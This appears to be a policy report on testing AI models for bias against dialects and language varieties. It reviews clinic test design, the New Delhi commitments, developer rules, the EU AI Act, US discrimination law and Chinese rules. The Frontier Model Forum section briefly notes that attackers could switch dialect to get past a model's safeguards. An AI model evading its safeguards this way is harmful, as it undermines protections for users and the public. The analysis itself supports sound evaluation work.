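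The judging test is a matched-guise test of how urgent a case is judged to be, instead of how a speaker's character is judged. It needs minor complaints as well as emergencies, because otherwise an assistant could pass by sending everyone to hospital. When a tester finds no failures in n cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 / n, or 1 per cent for 300 emergencies. If that is too high for chest pain or heavy bleeding, the clinics need more cases or a nurse who checks every message.

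Editing needs both kinds of measurement. The writers would mark the expressions they want to keep, rather than researchers supplying a list, and would record how worried they were when they wrote. One group of nurses would then estimate the writers' worry from the original messages and another group from the edited ones, so that no nurse's estimate was influenced by remembering the other version. The sample needs to be large because retention is a ratio of two uncertain numbers. In Chen and Chen's experiments, the standard error was at most 4 percentage points with 700 or more messages but reached 7.7 points with 372.

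The writing test is designed for replies in plain standard English with local spellings and terms. If the clinics also offered replies in Nigerian English or Nigerian Pidgin, they would need to test each separately, with readers who use that variety. Asking patients to explain the advice in their own words is better than asking whether they understood it, since people often say yes out of politeness.

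The clinics should recruit patients from several regions and with different levels of schooling, because graduates in Lagos may read and write differently from market traders in Kano. They should keep the questions private so that developers cannot train on them, and repeat the tests whenever the underlying model changes. A language model could help screen the answers once the clinics had checked its ratings against those of Nigerian judges, but it should not decide alone whether the assistant passes.

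The four results should also stay separate, because an assistant that understood patients and wrote clearly might have a respectable average even if it underestimated emergencies described in Nigerian English. The clinics could still use such an assistant to explain prescriptions, but they should leave decisions about urgency to a nurse.

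## What have companies and governments undertaken?

A clinic can test a model on its own patients' messages, but it cannot make the developer do so before release. The closest thing to an industry promise on testing is the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced at an international summit on 19 February 2026. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists them among the summit's official documents. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), the participants were Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere, along with Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket from India.

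### The New Delhi pledges

The companies made two voluntary pledges. The first is to publish anonymous statistics on how people use AI, so that governments can judge its effects on jobs and skills. Under the second, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", they will work with governments and local partners on datasets, benchmarks and expertise that "support evaluation in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts", according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). They keep "flexibility in the choice of tools and evaluation methodologies".

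Bhatia and colleagues describe this commitment as a clear but nonbinding requirement that developers evaluate their models in many languages, but the reported wording is weaker. A company that helped to build a Hindi benchmark could say it had kept its word even if it never published its own model's score. The reports mention no minimum number of languages or pass mark. The Asia Group says the usage statistics are due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, but gives no deadline for the evaluations.

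The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire that companies fill in about themselves. Readers can compare the answers, but doing so doesn't test the models.

The usage pledge could also help speakers of minoritised varieties, though that does not seem to have been its purpose. Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*, reports that companies may share the statistics directly or through international collaborations. If they broke the figures down by variety as well as by country, a hospital in Lagos could learn how many people already ask for medical advice in Nigerian English. Companies would have to do this without guessing individual users' ethnicity.

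At the summit, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called it a good sign "that there were any commitments at all" and hoped they would lead to binding agreements (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The American government endorsed the summit's separate declaration, which is also non-binding, but its delegate Michael Kratsios rejected centralised oversight of AI. A binding international rule on language testing therefore looks unlikely soon.

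### What critics want added

Bhatia and colleagues, who work for research and advocacy organisations in the United States, Europe and India, want more than the pledge contains. They ask for independent testing, because companies that open their models to outside researchers usually choose the researchers. They also want companies to promise not to threaten researchers who test models in good faith, a protection that some software companies already give people who look for security flaws.

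They accept that companies will do much of the testing, but want companies to publish detailed results regularly and tell the communities involved what has improved. A company can publish its scores and method while keeping the test questions private.

They also demand that local experts, speakers and likely users help shape an evaluation from the start. Companies tend to consult outsiders only occasionally, often as an afterthought. The evaluation should also match the setting of use. Before offering advice on reproductive health in Tagalog, for instance, a developer should test the model on that subject in the regions concerned and take local barriers to care into account, rather than rely on a good general score in Tagalog.

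None of these demands mentions dialect, but testing systems where they will be used would cover many dialects. A developer that tested a medical assistant with patients in Lagos would encounter Nigerian English and Pidgin even if no one had listed them.

### What signatories have published

Most of the work signatories have announced so far concerns languages. Anthropic is building tests of farming and legal tasks for India with the data company Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project, helped by experts from the Indian non-profits Digital Green and Adalat AI. Anthropic says it intends to release the tests. At the summit, Sarvam introduced a model covering 22 Indian languages, and Cohere's research arm released models covering more than 70 languages. These projects are substantial, but the number of languages a model covers doesn't measure how it treats different ways of writing the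 same language.

*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a later brief from the Frontier Model Forum, does address dialect. The forum is an industry body whose members include several of the signatories, and the brief cites the New Delhi pledge. The brief recommends that tests account for dialects and for mixing languages, that native speakers write the questions, and that testers report results by dialect where relevant instead of one overall score.

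The brief is about whether models help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It covers dialect mainly because an attacker could switch to one to get past a model's safeguards. A company following that reasoning might test whether AAE defeats a safety filter but not whether its model marks down job applicants who write in AAE. The recommended methods would work for both tests.

The forum also describes a joint exercise in which Singapore's AI Safety Institute and government bodies from several other countries translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Automated grades differed markedly from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Governments can evidently test models together without waiting for a treaty, although this exercise tested safeguards and not how well the models helped users.

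The newest pledge is even less specific about language, and none of its ten headings mentions language or culture. A British foundation published these principles for AI on 4 December 2026, after a meeting that King Charles had convened at Dumfries House in Scotland. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others as participants, and says the aim is not to prescribe regulation. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) points out that nobody checks whether companies comply. The principles could still help someone whom a model has misjudged, because they say people should be able to appeal to a human about the most consequential decisions in health, justice, education and security.

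Companies have accepted outside checks on other subjects. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the White House's AI task force expects leading developers to have partnerships with third-party evaluators by 31 December 2026 and independent compliance committees a month later. The penalty for missing these deadlines is unknown, but the arrangement has dates and outside evaluators, which the New Delhi pledge on languages lacks.

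### The developers' own rules

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec probably affect users more than summit pledges do, because the companies use them in training. Neither document binds its company as a law would, because the company can rewrite it at any time.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude includes a passage on pluralism. Anthropic wants Claude to help people on their own terms, to act in ways that people of many traditions could reasonably accept, and to be wary of "homogenizing or flattening the world's diversity". The passage is mainly about values and ways of life, but it comes close to the worry about a single writing norm. Anthropic also asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. This could be a reason to leave "do the needful" alone when a user asks for a grammar check, although Anthropic does not give this example.

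The constitution gives a more concrete case about language, in which a business tells Claude to use only formal English and a customer then writes in French. If Claude cannot tell whether the business meant to require English or only formality, it might reply formally in both languages. The constitution has no matching case for a customer who writes in AAE. "Formal English" would almost certainly mean standard English there, so the customer would get a standard reply, which many AAE speakers prefer anyway. It matters more whether Claude would understand and judge that customer as well as one who writes in standard English, and the constitution leaves this to a general commitment to fairness.

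Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model in a spoken conversation should respect all accents, keep its own accent consistent unless the user asks for a change, and adopt a requested accent without relying on stereotypes or mockery. Surveys of speakers support a similar approach, with a stable default and other varieties on request. OpenAI has no equivalent rule for written dialect. The Model Spec also has a general principle that models should treat similar cases alike and, by default, not discriminate on the basis of protected characteristics. That principle requires equal scores for equally good applications written in different dialects only if a developer recognises dialect as a possible proxy for race or origin.

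Neither company has written a rule on whether a model should preserve a minoritised language variety when it edits text, although one sentence would be enough.

### Tests that companies build

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presented a test of Indian languages and culture and noted that about 80 per cent of the world's people do not speak English as their main language. The test came out in November, three months before the summit, so it was not a result of the New Delhi pledge. According to AI Spectrum India's *OpenAI launches IndQA*, it has 2,278 questions in 12 languages and ten subject areas, including food, law and everyday life. OpenAI worked with 261 experts from across India, among them journalists, linguists and artists.

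At launch, GPT-5 scored about 35 per cent. That result is more than a year old, and OpenAI has since replaced the model several times. The score was also low by design, as with CulturALL, because OpenAI kept questions that its earlier models had failed.

IndQA covers varieties within a language only slightly. One of its 12 "languages" is Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians use in conversation, which a test in only standard Hindi and standard English would have missed. IndQA also includes English, but an English question about Indian food tests whether a model knows the food, not how it treats Indian English.

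OpenAI's older multilingual test is narrower in this respect. It consists of MMLU, a well-known set of exam questions, professionally translated into 14 languages, with one version for each language. The Spanish version, for example, is Latin American, and there is no separate version for Spain or for any one Latin American country. If a company reports only this kind of score, a buyer cannot tell whether the model performs worse when people write differently from the translators.

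### European rules on data

The EU's AI Act is the most relevant binding law. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, public benefits, emergency triage, policing and the courts. Dialect bias would do the most damage in roughly these same areas.

Under Article 10, the data used to train and test such a system must take into account, as far as its purpose requires, the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use it. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people concerned, and the provider must check it for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Under Article 13, the system's instructions must state, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. This could give a hospital or an employer much of the information it needs about a gap in performance between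 dialects.

The Act does not mention dialect here, so the duty depends on interpretation. If a company sells a tool for scoring written job applications in Ireland, Irish English is plainly part of the geographical setting, and a provider that tested the tool only on American English would have trouble defending that choice. The case for testing on the local dialect is weaker in Bavaria, where people usually write applications in standard German, but it becomes stronger if the tool also scores a recorded interview.

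The rule is also limited because it applies to the provider of the high-risk system, who is often not the developer of the underlying model. If a recruitment firm builds and sells a screening tool based on Claude, the firm is normally the provider. Anthropic would have to cooperate as a supplier and meet separate rules for general-purpose models, which mostly cover documentation, copyright and serious risks. The Act therefore puts the main duty on a company that knows the setting but cannot redo the model's original training.

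These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above. For most of these uses, providers will assess their own compliance. National authorities can then investigate, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. European standards bodies are writing the technical standards that will specify what providers must do. A provision in those standards on testing regional varieties would probably have more effect than any of the voluntary pledges.

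### When discrimination law covers dialect and accent

Discrimination law already applies whether or not a decision involves AI, but it rarely protects a way of speaking or writing in itself. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans employment discrimination on grounds that include race and national origin, so a worker who claims discrimination over a dialect or accent has to connect it to one of those grounds.

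Accent is the easier case. Under federal regulations, national-origin discrimination includes treating people worse because they have the linguistic characteristics of a national group, and courts generally ask whether an accent interferes with the job. In 1984, a Filipino-born dental laboratory supervisor won his case against the University of Oklahoma, which had demoted him because of his accent even though it did not prevent him from doing his work. Five years later, Manuel Fragante, also from the Philippines, lost his case against Honolulu. He had scored highest of more than 700 people on a written exam for a clerk's job, but the court accepted that the job required speaking to the public and that his accent would make this harder. By the same reasoning, an employer could not easily defend a tool that marked applicants down for their accent if the job involved little speech.

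Discrimination claims over written dialect are harder to make because people can change how they write. In 1980 an appeals court rejected a claim by Hector Garcia, a bilingual salesman fired for speaking Spanish at work. The court reasoned that his employer's rule did not discriminate against him because he could easily have complied by speaking English. An employer could similarly argue that an applicant was free to write in standard English. The applicant could reply that the employer's tool may treat dialect as a sign of laziness or low ability, rather than simply apply a language rule for the job.

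An applicant might also rely on disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it excludes one group much more than another without a business need. But this test compares races, not dialects, so it can miss a bias against a dialect. Suppose a tool recommends half of all applicants who write in standard English but only a quarter of equally good applicants who write in AAE. If a fifth of Black applicants and no white applicants write in AAE, the tool recommends 45 per cent of Black applicants (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 25) and 50 per cent of white applicants. The ratio is 0.9, above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, even though writing in AAE halves an applicant's chances.

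Federal enforcement of this doctrine has also weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Individuals can still sue, and a federal court has allowed applicants to sue the software company Workday on the theory that its screening tools made it an agent of the employers who used them. That case concerns age, race and disability, not dialect. Workday sells hiring software, and it is unclear whether the same theory could apply to the developer of a model inside such a tool.

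In 1979 a federal judge in Michigan found that a school district in Ann Arbor had failed Black children by not taking their home dialect, AAE, into account when teaching them to read. The judge relied on a law that requires schools to help pupils overcome language barriers, and ordered the district to help its teachers recognise the dialect. The ruling is old and concerned schools, but it shows that a law about language can cover a variety of English.

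Speakers of regional dialects have less protection when the dialect is not linked to ethnicity. German equal-treatment law, for example, covers ethnic origin, but in 2010 a labour court in Stuttgart held that East Germans are not an ethnic group. The applicant had received her papers back with a minus sign and the word "Ossi", slang for an East German, written on them. A Bavarian would face the same difficulty if a tool marked them down for their dialect. This is a gap in protection, since experiments by Bui and colleagues found clear bias against such speakers.

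### Does American policy on "woke AI" discourage this work?

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order does not apply to models sold to other customers, but a company is unlikely to train a separate model for the government, so the order may influence the models other customers use too.

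The order does not prohibit aligning models with language varieties. Understanding AAE as accurately as standard English makes a model more accurate, and scoring equal applications equally makes it more neutral. A setting that lets users choose a variety also fits the order's exception for judgements that users have asked for or can readily see.

The risk lies in how officials might interpret the order. It objects to models that incorporate concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", and much of the research on dialect uses these or similar terms. A cautious company might avoid publishing a test of racial bias in its model's judgements of AAE, or describe it as a test of accuracy. The policy gives companies more reason to relabel such work than to change it. A further order in December 2025 criticised a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination on the grounds that it could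 force models to produce false results. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any developer has dropped work on dialect because of these orders.

### China's rules on values

The Chinese government's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that, for example, incites people to undermine state power or national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities.

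A technical standard sets numerical thresholds for this. A developer must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers to a random sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. To limit evasion, the developer must also keep a second set of questions that the model ought to answer, on subjects including Chinese culture, customs and history. The model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these.

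These rules are binding and include measurable targets and checks before release, which is more than critics have obtained from the New Delhi pledge. But the authorities use the checks to enforce the state's values, including on people in China who reject those values. So a strict, local test can still fail to represent the variety of views in a country.

The measures also require developers to prevent discrimination on grounds including ethnicity and region. A model that treated regional usage as a sign of low ability might break this rule. The rule comes closer to protecting dialect speakers than most Western discrimination law, but it is unclear how far the authorities enforce it for dialect.

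### Are varieties within a language covered?

| Undertaking | Binding? | What it concerns | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi commitments | No | Languages and cultural contexts | Companies report on themselves |
| Dumfries House Principles | No | Neither language nor culture by name | Nobody |
| Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec | Only as company policy | Pluralism of values, some cases on languages, and accents in speech (OpenAI) | The companies |
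| IndQA | No | Indian languages and culture, including Hinglish | OpenAI |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Yes, from December 2027 | The setting of use, which could include varieties | Mostly providers, then national authorities |
| US employment discrimination law | Yes | Accent or dialect if linked to race or national origin | Courts and agencies, usually after a complaint |
| US order on "woke AI" | Yes, for federal purchases | Truthfulness and ideological neutrality | The agencies that buy the models |
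| China's Interim Measures | Yes | State values, and discrimination by ethnicity or region | The authorities, partly before release |

These rules and pledges therefore cover language varieties mostly indirectly, and the protection depends on who the speaker is. An AAE speaker rejected by an American employer's tool may have a legal claim, but must first find out that the tool marked down the dialect and then prove racial discrimination. An Irish applicant may benefit from the AI Act's rule on geographical setting once it applies. A Nigerian patient depends on a company counting Nigerian English as an underrepresented "cultural context", and the company could satisfy the New Delhi pledge by testing Yoruba and Hausa instead. No rule or pledge clearly applies to the office worker in Mumbai whose "kindly" a model removes, though this harm is the smallest of the four.

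It would take only a few more words for the New Delhi pledge to name language varieties. The Frontier Model Forum already recommends reporting results by dialect where relevant, and the signatories could adopt that wording for ordinary uses such as health advice and hiring before they meet in Geneva in 2027.
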